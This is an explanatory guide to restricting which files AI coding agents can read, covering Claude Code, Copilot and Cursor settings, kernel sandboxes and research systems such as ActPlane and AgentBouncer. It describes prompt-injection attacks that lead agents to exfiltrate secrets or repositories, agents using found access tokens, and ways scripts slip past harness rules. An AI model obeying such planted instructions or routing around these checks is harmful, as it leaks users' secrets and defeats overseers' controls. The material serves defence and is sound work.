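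5. Aletheia puts the permission back and repeats the comparison with each of the others. Testing *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs.

In their example, a developer wants to rename a function, and the instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. The agent still renames the function correctly when the connection to that server is blocked, so it doesn't need the connection. The check in step 4 matters because permissions overlap. For example, removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent still has permission to read the whole folder.

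Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the evaluation and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. But every test used the same small renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5. An upload is easy to recognize as unnecessary when the task is to rename a function. Using the method to decide which of 60 source files matter to a clock bug would be much harder, and nobody has yet reported trying it.

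The clinic could try it with 61 runs, removing one file at a time. A failed run would not prove that the agent needed the missing file, since it might have failed for some other reason. A successful run would show only that the agent could do without that one file. If two files both explain how the system stores times, the agent can do without either one but perhaps not without both, so removing all the "unnecessary" files at once could make the repair fail. Shi and colleagues say that their method does not find the smallest possible set.

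The tests also have to cover everything the clinic cares about. If none of them checks the text-message reminders, the library's documentation page will look unnecessary, and the agent could send reminders for the wrong hour. The clinic would also have to fix the bug before it knew which files the fix required, so the method suits recurring work, such as a weekly update, better than a one-time bug.

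There may not be a single smallest set of permissions for a task. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the published permission tables for Google's services and for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft's business services. An agent that needs to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, can use either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations, including some that change data, while the other covers 565 operations but is read-only. Neither contains the other, so which counts as smaller depends on whether the owner worries more about damage or disclosure.

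Xu found at least two such minimal choices for 30–33% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the main group of Google tasks. The tasks came from the structure of the tables, so real agents may encounter more than one minimal choice more or less often than this. The problem arises because the permissions come in bundles. The clinic may face the same kind of choice if it can grant only whole folders or repositories, but if it can list files one by one and knows exactly which 40 it needs, the smallest list is those 40.

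### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with too little access and can acquire more. The agent always holds a small baseline. Its owner sets an envelope, which is the most access it may ever acquire, and the organization sets a ceiling, which rules out certain combinations of access. At the clinic, the baseline might be the file that assigns slots, along with its tests, and the envelope might be the rest of the source folder and tests. The passwords and hidden acceptance tests would stay outside the envelope.

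Each addition to the baseline is temporary and draws on a budget for as long as the agent holds it. The cost per minute is

cost = *s* × the sum of (*h* × *w*) over all the additions.

Here *w* is the power of the permission, which in the paper's example is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent keeps making requests. The factor *s* rises as the session approaches the ceiling. The example ceiling forbids combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. If φ is the share of that combination already present, then *s* = 1 ÷ (1 − φ), which gives 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two. The agent can see how much of its budget each option would use before choosing, and it can give up access early to save budget. When the budget runs out, the agent returns to the baseline.

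In a simulated build repair, the agent reads code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then reads and writes for six minutes at 14 units a minute, for a total of 93 units. If it had requested 20 minutes of read and write access at the start, the total would have been 240 units.

In a simulated attack, the agent reads hostile text containing instructions to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent obtains eight private repositories before the budget blocks a ninth, and the ceiling blocks publication throughout. The owner then receives one request for 22 private repositories when the agent should be summarizing public issues, and would presumably notice.

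Both cases use parameters chosen to show how the idea works and are not experimental results. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the central question is whether models will respond to costs at all. Models might ignore the costs, or save budget by reading too little and doing the job badly. The guarantees also assume that every access goes through the system that issues permissions.

A more basic weakness for read limits is that the budget counts how long the agent holds access, but an agent can read a file in seconds. In the simulated attack, nothing reached the public, yet the agent had at least 11 minutes with each of the eight repositories. With a hosted model, whatever it read in that time has already gone to the provider. When nobody can undo the misuse of some kind of access, Parkinson and colleagues recommend putting that access under the ceiling or requiring approval for each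 use. At the clinic, that would cover the passwords, the hidden tests and probably the supplier's code.

The scheme could still help the clinic learn which files its agent needs. The system suggests that the owner add a permission to the baseline if the agent acquires it in enough of its recent tasks, and remove permissions that go unused. For example, the agent might have asked for the time-zone code in 15 of 20 bug fixes. But the log records the files the agent opened, whether or not the work required them. If the clinic's agent reads like OpenHands in the *ContextBench* tests, where 60% of the opened files were unnecessary, a baseline built from its log would include many files it doesn't need.

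## Rules checked by the agent's own software

The harness is the easiest place to enforce the clinic's limits on what its agent may read. Every read begins as a tool call, which the harness can refuse. A developer can usually set up the rules in a few minutes without an administrator. The main weakness is that the harness can check only the request, and a request to run a program may not show which files the program will open.

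### How Claude Code decides a read request

Claude Code has one of the more detailed rule systems. A rule names a tool and, in parentheses, what the rule applies to, so `Read(passwords.env)` covers reads of a file with that name. The developer puts each rule in one of three lists. Deny rules block a tool call, ask rules make Claude Code check with the user first, and allow rules let the call through without a question. As Anthropic described the system in November 2026, a read request goes through roughly these steps:

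1. Claude Code runs any hooks, which are the user's own scripts for inspecting tool calls. A hook can block the call.
2. It works out where the path leads. A symbolic link is a file that merely points to another file, so Claude Code checks both the link and its target.
3. If a deny rule matches, Claude Code refuses the call.
4. If an ask rule matches, it asks the user.
5. If an allow rule matches, the read goes ahead.
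6. If no rule matches, the default applies. The agent can read anything in its working directories, meaning the folder where the developer started it and any folders added since. For files elsewhere, the outcome depends on the permission mode.
7. Just before opening an approved file, the tool confirms that the path still leads to the same place. Otherwise someone could swap the link after the check.

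The first matching rule decides, even if a later rule is more specific. If the clinic denies a whole folder and allows one file inside it, the agent still cannot read that file. A deny rule applies to a link if either the link or its target matches, while an allow rule applies only if both do.

A deny rule in any settings file overrides an allow rule in any other, and a company can deploy rules that its developers cannot change. However, on a machine with no company settings and no Team or Enterprise login, a type of add-on called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block. A developer working alone therefore has to trust any mods they use as well as the rules.

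Checking deny rules first makes it awkward to write an allowlist within a project. The clinic cannot deny the whole source folder and then allow the 44 source files on its list. A deny rule that starts with an exclamation mark can cancel part of an earlier one, but it cannot restore access to a file in a folder that another rule blocks entirely. The clinic could copy the 60 permitted files into a separate folder and start the agent there, but the booking system probably wouldn't run without the rest of its code.

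### A rule for the password file

Suppose the production passwords are in `passwords.env` in the project's top folder, and the clinic adds `Read(passwords.env)` to the deny list. A pattern with only a file name matches at any depth below the current folder, so the rule also covers a copy in a subfolder. It does not cover a backup called `passwords-old.env`. The broader pattern `*passwords*` would cover the backup, but it might also block `reset_passwords.py`, which is ordinary source code.

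Anthropic explains which reads such a rule covers:

| How the contents could reach the agent | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| The agent's own tool for reading files | Yes |
| The agent's own search tools | Yes, as a "best-effort attempt" |
| The developer mentions the file in a prompt or has it open in a connected editor | Yes, also best-effort |
| A familiar shell command that names the file, such as `cat` or `head` | Yes |
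| A shell command that searches a whole folder without naming the file | No |
| A script or other program that opens the file itself | No |

The last row shows a serious gap for the clinic. The agent has to run the tests, and a test that connects to a database may load the password file and print its contents when the connection fails. The agent can also edit the code that the tests run. To block every program from reading the file, Anthropic recommends turning on the operating-system sandbox, which applies the same deny rules.

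Developers can also easily write a rule that protects the wrong files. A path that starts with a single slash usually starts from the root of the disk, but in a Claude Code rule the starting point depends on which settings file contains the rule. In a developer's personal settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` protects a folder inside Claude Code's own configuration folder and leaves the project's `secrets` folder readable. A file called `.claudeignore` has no effect. The agent works normally after either mistake, so the developer may never notice. A new rule is worth testing with a dummy file, because asking the agent to read the real one would leak the passwords if the rule failed.

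### Reads outside the project

A separate setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, stops the agent's file tools from accessing any path outside the working directories. It applies in all permission modes, including the one that skips approval prompts, and no allow rule can override it. To let the agent read another folder, the user has to add it as a working directory. Anthropic leaves the setting off by default. Once a user turns it on, a downloaded project cannot turn it off.

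If the clinic's other four items are all in the project folder, this setting cuts the number of files the file tools can read from 12,000 to 1,900. Excess, the share of those files the task doesn't need, falls only from 99.7% to 97.9%. The setting is still worthwhile, because the 10,100 blocked files may include other clients' projects and the developer's personal documents. But it doesn't block access to the passwords, the hidden acceptance tests or the supplier's library.

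Under this setting, if Claude Code can't work out which locations a shell command will use, it asks the user instead of refusing, even in modes that normally skip the question. When the sandbox is on, the block also covers commands that run inside it.

These rules protect only developers who set them up. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured.

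### Copilot and Cursor

GitHub calls its version content exclusion. An administrator lists paths for a repository, an organization or a whole enterprise, and Copilot then offers no suggestions in the matching files, leaves them out of its chat answers and skips them in code review. One pattern can exclude every `.env` file on a developer's machine, according to GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository*. The administrator of a single repository cannot remove exclusions that the organization has set, so content exclusion is closer to mandatory access control than a rule in a developer's own settings is. Changes can take up to 30 minutes to reach an editor that is already open.

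Content exclusion did not work in Copilot CLI until September 2, 2026, according to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). The feature requires a Business or Enterprise plan. In August, GitHub had also listed agent mode in code editors as unsupported, and the September announcement covers only the app and the CLI, so exclusions may still not apply to the Copilot agent inside an editor.

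GitHub also says that exclusions do not apply to symbolic links or to repositories on remote file systems, and that the editor may pass information derived from an excluded file to the AI, such as the definition that appears when a programmer points at a function's name. Even that could be more than the supplier of the clinic's licensed library permits.

The attack on Copilot CLI that Adversa reported in October stole `.env.prod`, a file that an organization can now exclude. Excluding it might have prevented the theft, but only if exclusions also apply to files that a shell command prints. According to the announcement, Copilot "won't use excluded files as context", but that wording doesn't make clear whether shell output is covered.

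Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, blocks the agent's own tools from opening any file that matches a pattern in `.cursorignore`, a file in the project's top folder. Cursor's *Ignore files* warns that terminal commands and tools from connected outside services may still read the ignored files. According to a reply in the company's forum thread *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*, Cursor's sandbox can apply the ignore file to terminal commands, but only if the project uses Git. Without Git to mark where the project ends, Cursor might have to scan an entire home folder for matching files, which would be slow.

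Cursor's own sources disagree about whether it ignores `.env` files by default. The help page says it does, but a forum reply in *Dot env files are being read by the agent* says that version 2.5 deliberately removed the old defaults and that users now have to add these files themselves. The clinic should list its password file explicitly, which is harmless if the help page is right.

An ignore file also reveals where the secrets are to anyone who reads it. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, has a similar file called `.agentsignore` and hides it from the agent's file tools. Docker also resolves links before matching, so an agent can't use those tools to reach an ignored file through a link.

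### Instructions in plain language

A developer can also write "Do not read passwords.env" in an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. The harness does not check that the model obeys it. Anthropic explains that such instructions influence what the agent tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested how much an instruction file achieves on its own. Four coding agents worked on small programming projects with no instruction file, a 278-word file of rules, or a neutral file of the same length. Hidden tests checked their work. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts and published the hypotheses and analysis code before the main run.

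Three of the agents also worked on projects designed to tempt them. In one type, a service rejected the agent's request, but the project's documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use". The other types involved a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction and an invented software package. In every type except the one with the invented package, Dhuri could put a gate in front of the service. The gate was an ordinary program that blocked and recorded forbidden requests.

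With the gate in place, agents made forbidden requests in 3 of 45 runs without an instruction file and 2 of 45 with the rules. All five cases involved OpenCode, an agent running a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked all of these requests. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service refused three of them.

These numbers are too small to show whether the rules changed what the agents attempted. The most useful test would have compared having the rules with having no file, both without the gate, but an error in Dhuri's script kept the gate on in both conditions. In one test, the rules may have had some effect. Without them, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs. With them, no such token reached the service, though the gate had to block one attempt.

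The rules also unexpectedly reduced the share of hidden tests that Codex CLI passed, from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the results of the other three agents changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One required the agent to do exactly what the task specified, and the other required it to add idempotency keys, which are labels that let a service recognize a repeated request. Three agents followed the task, but Codex CLI added the keys and failed tests that were not written to handle them.

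Dhuri studied requests to a service, not file reads, but the same kind of conflict could easily arise at the clinic. If the instruction file forbids reading the passwords and the developer asks the agent to find out why the database connection fails, the agent has to decide which matters more. Two agents might decide differently, but a deny rule blocks both, at least for the reads it covers.

Instruction files are still useful for rules that can't be written as file paths. A sentence explaining why the passwords are off limits might also keep the agent from wasting time on other ways to open the file.

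### Fixed permission tiers

Instead of writing rules for each file, a company can assign each agent to a tier with a fixed set of tools. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, proposes five:

| Tier | Intended work | Changing files | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readonly | exploring and reviewing code | no | no |
| Scribe | scanning code and writing documentation | in declared folders only | no |
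| Operations | version control, builds and deployment | yes | yes |
| Specialist | coding and analysis | yes | yes |
| Orchestrator | coordinating the work | yes | yes |

Madatha's software checks the tier when someone installs an agent's definition, and the installation fails if the definition lists a tool that its tier doesn't include. Ordinary code makes this decision, so persuading a model can't change the result. A separate blocklist covers commands associated with past attacks on software suppliers and applies to every tier.

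After installation, enforcement depends on the harness. Madatha reports that, as of June 2026, Claude Code rejected tools that were not on an agent's list, while Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro did little or nothing to enforce such a list. Few developers seem to declare limits at all. In a survey of 6,145 agent configuration files from public projects, fewer than 1% declared any permission boundaries, though Madatha considers that figure only indicative because the detection program was fragile.

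These tiers mostly limit what an agent can change or run. They all allow it to read files, so putting the clinic's agent in the lowest tier would not by itself protect the passwords. But an agent without shell commands can't run a script that opens the password file. It has to use the harness's own tools, which check paths, or whatever outside tools the developer has connected. Combining the readonly tier with a deny rule therefore gives much stronger protection than either alone. Similarly, in Claude Code, a deny rule that names only the shell tool removes that tool completely.

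But the agent needs the shell to run tests. The developer could run them by hand and paste in the results, which might be tolerable for one bug but not for daily work.

### Matching commands instead of files

If the agent keeps its shell, the harness has to judge each command from its text. This is difficult because the text may not show which files the command will open. That can depend on the current folder, on links, or on the contents of a script that the command starts. The command might also omit the protected file's name, use another name for it, or call a program that isn't on the denylist. The harness would practically have to run a script to know for certain which files it will open.

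Checking access when a file is opened avoids most of these problems. By then a program has asked the operating system for a particular file, so the wording of the original command no longer matters. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) notes that a command names a program and "only the open names a file". Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the command's text instead, and Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

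Roy uses Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow, some of whose files hold confidential scientific models. For five weeks, Roy kept a record of a denylist meant to stop the agent from reading two protected paths, one folder and one file. Each rule named one command and one path. The paths stayed the same throughout, but the list grew enormously:

| Version | Rules | Different commands named | New commands |
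|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 10 | |
| First revision | 488 | 128 | 118 |
| Second revision | 540 | 141 | 13 |
| Third revision | 556 | 145 | 4 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 145 | 0 |

The last column suggests that, by the end, the list was probably close to complete for the commands that came up in Roy's ordinary work. But nobody was trying to get around the list, and it won't include a script that the agent writes for itself.

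The fourth revision added 30 rules to cover 15 commands that had been blocked for the folder but not for the single file. The two paths had separate command lists, and nothing checked that they matched. A person reading 556 rules could easily miss such a gap. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of protected items, which fixes this error, but the rules still rely on matching text, which remains a weakness.

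Matching commands also blocks harmless work. Agents often chain several commands on one line, and if one of them breaks a rule, Claude Code refuses the whole line. Roy found 64 refusals in seven weeks of ordinary research, 54 of them for chains in which only one command broke a rule. In a typical case, a rule against deletion blocked a line that would have deleted an old build folder, configured the program and compiled it again.

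That is about nine refusals a week, and the agent can resend the harmless commands separately, so the disruption seems modest. Only four of the 64 refusals were classed as concerning a protected file. Another 28 came from rules that confined the agent to certain places, 26 from rules against destructive commands, and five from Roy's deliberate tests, and one fitted no category. The pattern might be very different in a project whose protected files are in daily use. The record includes only the commands that Claude Code refused, so it can't show how many reads of protected files got past the list.

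## Boundaries enforced by the operating system

A program can open a file only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk, memory and network. A check there covers the reads that the harness's own rules miss.

The kernel also runs separately from the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four personal-assistant agents, including the popular OpenClaw. All four checked file access at the same privilege level they used to process incoming text, so an attacker who took over the agent could probably bypass the checks. The study left out coding agents, but according to the University of Vermont, Claude Code's permission rules also run inside the Claude Code process.

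### Five kinds of boundary

The table lists five boundaries, roughly from weakest to strongest, though a badly configured virtual machine can protect a file less well than a separate account.

| Boundary | What its rules can name | Who can set it up | Do programs the agent starts inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | files and folders, by owner and group | an administrator | yes, unless one of them can switch accounts |
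| Sandbox on the process | files and folders, by path | often the user | yes |
| Type enforcement (SELinux) | labels on files and programs | an administrator | yes, unless the policy gives a program a new label |
| Container | the folders placed inside it | anyone allowed to run containers | yes |
| Virtual machine | the folders shared with it | anyone allowed to run virtual machines | yes |

The clinic's administrator creates a separate account called `agent`, gives it access to the source folder and the tests, and makes the password file readable only by the developer. If a test that the agent started tries to open the password file, the kernel blocks it. The agent can't change the file's permissions because it doesn't own the file. The harness also runs under the new account, so the limit covers the agent's file-reading tool as well as its shell commands. Many Linux systems make new files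 readable by every account by default, so the agent may still be able to read a backup of the password file. The protection also fails if the agent can act as an administrator, who can normally read everything.

A process sandbox restricts one program and anything it starts, without changing the developer's account. macOS includes one called Seatbelt. On Linux, the tool bubblewrap starts a program with its own view of the disk, which can leave out chosen files. Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a program restrict its own access. The program lists the folders it still needs, and the kernel blocks access to the rest. The program can tighten these rules later but not loosen them. A harness can use Landlock without an administrator's help. Installing bubblewrap usually requires an administrator. Anthropic notes that on Ubuntu 24.04 and later, someone must also adjust a default security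 policy that blocks bubblewrap.

SELinux, another part of the Linux kernel, puts a label on every file and every running program. The kernel refuses any access that the administrator's policy doesn't permit, even to the file's owner. The clinic could label the passwords as secret and run the agent under a label with no permission to read secrets. This is mandatory access control, so neither the developer nor the agent can relax it. But somebody has to write that policy, because systems that come with SELinux turned on usually leave the programs a user starts largely unrestricted. A copied file normally takes the label of its new folder, so if the developer copies the passwords into the source folder, the agent can read the copy.

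A container gives the agent its own set of files. workmux's *Alternatives* explains that host files "do not exist inside the sandbox" unless someone mounts them, which makes them available in the container. This works like an allowlist, so the agent can't read a new backup saved outside the mounted folders. But a container shares the laptop's kernel, and programs have escaped from containers through kernel bugs. An agent that controls the software that runs the containers also effectively controls the whole machine.

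A virtual machine has its own kernel. The University of Cambridge describes a lightweight kind, the microVM, as a materially stronger boundary than a container, because a program trying to escape must first break through hardware-enforced isolation. Anthropic recommends virtual machines for running scripts and tool calls, especially those that contact outside web services. A virtual machine doesn't protect files inside it from the agent running there. If the developer shares the whole project folder with it, the agent can read `passwords.env` as easily as on the laptop.

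### What Claude Code's sandbox allows by default

Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, it is off by default. Once a user turns it on, commands can write only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. But they can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Release notes from Anthropic (2026) for October 30 to November 10 list no change to this default, though they do list a new setting that stops the file tools from writing outside the working directories.

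The default is convenient because commands need to read compilers, libraries and other tools from all over the disk. It also prevents a lot of damage. But if the clinic turned on the sandbox and changed nothing else, commands could still read nearly all of the laptop's 12,000 files.

Other defaults let the agent keep working without the sandbox. Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a required package is missing, and always does so on native Windows. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry, unless Claude Code is in the mode that skips permission prompts or an existing rule allows the command. These defaults conflict with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access by default. Users can follow the principle more closely by using `failIfUnavailable`, which keeps Claude Code from starting without its sandbox,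 and by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, which stops the retries. Claude Code is not unusual in this. NCC Group, a security company, reports that some coding agents leave sandboxing off by default and that implementations differ between operating systems.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The Read tool, the user's hooks and local servers for outside tools run outside it. The Read tool can therefore still open a path that the sandbox blocks, unless a permission rule blocks it too. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or a separate program called the sandbox runtime.

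### Closing the home directory and reopening the project

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives a short configuration that blocks commands from reading the user's home directory but lets them read the current project:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The tilde means the home directory. In the project's settings file, `.claude/settings.json`, the dot means the project's top folder, but in the developer's personal settings it means Claude Code's configuration folder, so the project would stay unreadable. This is an easy mistake to make, and *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, notes published by the software firm makandra, puts a similar configuration in the personal file. The firm also allows reading of the language tools and caches in the home directory, which many projects need. Its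 example runs all `git` commands outside the sandbox, so the ban on reading the home directory doesn't apply to them.

For the clinic, the short version has a more serious problem. Reopening the project also reopens the passwords and the hidden acceptance tests, which are inside it. Arrange Act Assert, a programming blog, warns about this trap and blocks the secret files in the same list. The clinic's version might look like this:

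```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./passwords.env)", "Read(./acceptance/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/", "./passwords.env", "./acceptance"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The `permissions` part covers the Read tool, and the `sandbox` part covers commands. Claude Code merges the two when it builds the sandbox, so the second list partly repeats the first, but the repetition makes the intention clear.

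Whether this works depends on which rule takes precedence when two overlap. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that `allowRead` took precedence over `denyRead`. Taken literally, that meant the permission to read the reopened project would have overridden the ban on the password file. By October, the rule with the narrower path took precedence, so the ban on `passwords.env` now overrides the permission for the folder that contains it. The University of Vermont's guide still gives the older rule. The clinic should update Claude Code and test the configuration on a dummy file first.

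This configuration is stored in the project, where the agent can edit files, so the sandbox stops commands from writing to Claude Code's settings files. No setting can exempt any of those files. A user can remove the protection only by turning off file restrictions altogether, which a project's own settings can't do.

If the laptop's other 10,100 files are all in the home directory, commands can now read 1,849 files instead of 12,000. Only 40 of those are needed, so excess is still 97.8%, but commands can no longer read the passwords, the hidden tests or the other projects. Secrets can also be in environment variables, the settings a program receives from whatever started it. The sandbox removes only the variables that the user lists.

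With the narrower-path rule, the clinic could block the source folder and allow only the 44 source files on its allowlist, which was awkward to do with the harness's rules. But the tests have to load the rest of the source to run, and the sandbox applies the same limits to them as to any other command, so the agent could still read any file the tests need. The licensed library is still readable for the same reason. Protecting it requires a way to let programs use a file that the agent can't read.

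Tests that need a database usually can't connect to it from inside the sandbox, because commands there reach the network only through a proxy, which most database drivers ignore. Anthropic suggests running the affected script outside the sandbox and asking the user to approve each run. The script then has the developer's full access, including to the production passwords, and Claude can edit the script if it is in the project. On Linux, a safer solution is for the tests to start a temporary database of invented patients, because a sandboxed command can reach servers that it started itself.

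### ActPlane: rules that follow a program's actions

Ordinary sandboxes control access to files and networks, but they can't easily enforce rules about the order of events, such as "run the tests before saving a new version." When they block an action, they return a bare error that may confuse the agent. Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane to address both problems.

ActPlane uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small programs inside the kernel. A privileged process loads the owner's rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't weaken them. The agent may add its own rules while it works, such as narrower limits for a helper agent, but a check in the kernel rejects any that would loosen an earlier one. The rules apply to the agent and to every program it starts.

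In ActPlane's language, a read limit for the clinic might look like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"
rule no-passwords:
  block open file "**/passwords.env" if AGENT
  because "Production passwords are off limits. Use the test database."
```

Each rule has one of three effects. `block` prevents an action, `kill` ends the program just after it, and `notify` only sends the agent a message. `block` is the right choice for a read limit, because a program may pass on what it read before `kill` ends it.

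ActPlane can also track where data goes. A program that reads a file of secrets gets a label, which spreads to the programs it starts and the files it writes. Another rule can then stop anything with that label from connecting to the network. This could prevent a script from leaking the clinic's passwords, but the harness would need an exception to connect to a hosted model's provider.

Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules from the 64 projects whose instruction files they had studied. For each rule, a model wrote two sequences of actions that obeyed it and three that broke it: one directly, one through a script and one through a file that looked harmless. This gave 190 sequences, 114 of which broke a rule. An outcome counted as correct if the system left a permitted action alone, or if it caught a violation and the agent then moved toward obeying the rule.

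| System | What it does | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected, of 114 | Wrongful interventions, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | a model judges each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Tool-call patterns | fixed rules match the call's text | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | tracks data between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | checks in the kernel and returns bare errors | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
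| ActPlane | checks in the kernel and explains each refusal | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The systems did about equally well on direct violations, but the three that checked only tool calls caught almost none of the violations hidden in harmless-looking files. This is good evidence for checking below the harness. ActPlane scored a similar 77.4% with a different model.

The score is less useful for judging a read limit, because it depends on what the agent does after a refusal. If the kernel refuses to open the password file, the passwords are safe whether or not the agent understands why. ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations with explanations and 75.4% without them, but the agent went on to obey the rule in 97.7% of detected cases with explanations and only 31.4% without.

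ActPlane missed cases mainly because the model that translated the written rules into ActPlane's language made some of them too narrow. It made others too broad, which caused 17 of the 18 wrongful interventions. After the model saw evidence from the missed cases and revised its rules once, detection rose to 94.7%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the revised rules were tested on the same cases. Translation errors are much less likely when a rule only bans one named file.

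Few of the rules in the study concerned reading. A model translated all 607 rules that ActPlane could enforce into checks. Of these checks, 60% covered starting programs and 37% covered changing files.

Two other tests covered whole tasks. On 21 coding tasks, ActPlane raised scores by 9.9 points for following the user's request and 9.7 for implementation and testing, but by only 2.8 for obeying rules in general. On 361 workplace tasks that called for something unsafe, such as leaking credentials, a model wrote the rules from the task description before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. The other 28 included harmful messages, harmful file contents and changes inside services that ActPlane could not observe. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without it.

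The checks add little time. With 32 rules loaded, a replay of an agent's work took 1.9% longer. Building the Linux kernel, which constantly opens files and starts programs, took 6.5% longer, and with 100 rules the overhead was at most 8.4%. The time to open one file rose from 0.6 to 13.4 microseconds with 100 rules, while a model typically takes seconds to produce its next step. No rule was triggered during these measurements, so they leave out the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

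### AgentBouncer: a language model that judges system calls

Fixed rules can't anticipate everything a task will need. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, instead have a language model decide the doubtful cases. Their system examines system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, such as opening a file or connecting to a server:

1. The kernel pauses the call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which runs outside the agent's environment.
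2. AgentBouncer looks for an earlier decision on the same request. It then checks a fixed profile of 60 permitted patterns, such as running standard system programs, and any earlier permission for a whole folder.
3. If nothing matches, it gives the request to a language model, along with the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for making it.
4. The model judges whether the request is necessary and whether it is safe. It refuses anything unsafe. The less clearly the task needs a request, the surer the model must be that the request is safe.
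5. The kernel carries out the call or returns a permission error. AgentBouncer tells the agent about any calls that the model refused.

The shortcuts in step 2 make this practical. An ordinary task produced about 28,000 decisions, and the language model made only 7.8 of them on average. Judging every call with the model would have taken about 25 hours and cost $13 per task.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with real bug-fixing tasks and delivered each goal in four ways, for 340 attacks. They hid the attack in the task description, in a tool that secretly did something extra, in a script already on the machine, or in the project's own tests. They compared AgentBouncer with five existing defenses and with its own fixed profile:

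| Defense | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec | tool calls, with fixed rules | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | the opening prompt, with a model | 84.12% | 75.29% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | tool calls, with a model | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| Drift | tool calls, against a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% |
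| AgentSentinel | system events, after they happen | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed profile alone | system calls, with fixed rules | 0% | 8.24% |
| AgentBouncer | system calls, with fixed rules and a model | 10.59% | 72.94% |

AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 to a task that otherwise took about a minute. The delay is tolerable if nobody is waiting for the result. All the main comparisons used one agent, mini-swe-agent, so another agent might behave differently.

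The result for the fixed profile is weaker evidence against fixed rules than it seems, because this profile was never meant to work alone. It blocked the agent from writing changes to the project, which any ordinary sandbox would allow. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks with a known pattern.

AgentBouncer aims to keep secrets from reaching untrusted destinations, so it is not strictly a read limit. Its design assumes that the agent may read passwords and keys on the machine, and that the model's provider is trustworthy. In one attack, a hidden program tried to read a security configuration file and send it to an unknown server. The model allowed the read in three of the four versions of the attack but blocked the sending in all four.

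The model refuses some reads, since its instructions tell it to deny access to credential files unless the task explicitly requires them. But it is also weakest on reads, since most of the 36 successful attacks were partial steps that didn't look clearly malicious, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without doing anything with it. Text in the task description can also mislead the model. Attacks that included such text succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for those that didn't.

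At the clinic, the model would probably protect the production passwords during the clock repair. It might release them if the developer asked why the database connection was failing, because reading them would then seem necessary. Its instructions give it little reason to protect the hidden acceptance tests or the supplier's library, because they also tell it to allow files in the project's workspace. The clinic could block all three by listing them in AgentBouncer's profile as files that nothing may read, since a fixed refusal there overrides a fixed permission and applies without the model's judgment. But the booking system would then lose access to the library too, and its tests would fail.

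## Letting software use code that the AI may not read

The booking system needs the supplier's text-message library to build, and the compiler has to open the library's source files each time. The license forbids showing those files to third parties, so a hosted model must not read them. The clinic therefore wants to let the compiler read the library while preventing the agent from reading it. This rule is hard to enforce because the agent has to start the compiler to find out whether its repair works.

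Roy has the same problem with the fluid-flow program, which doesn't build without its protected models. Some of these models are unpublished research, and others came with licenses that let the group publish results but not share the algorithms.

### Why the two reads look the same

The compiler's read ends in machine code on the same laptop. The agent's read ends in its context, which goes to the model's provider. The usual rules don't look at where the contents go:

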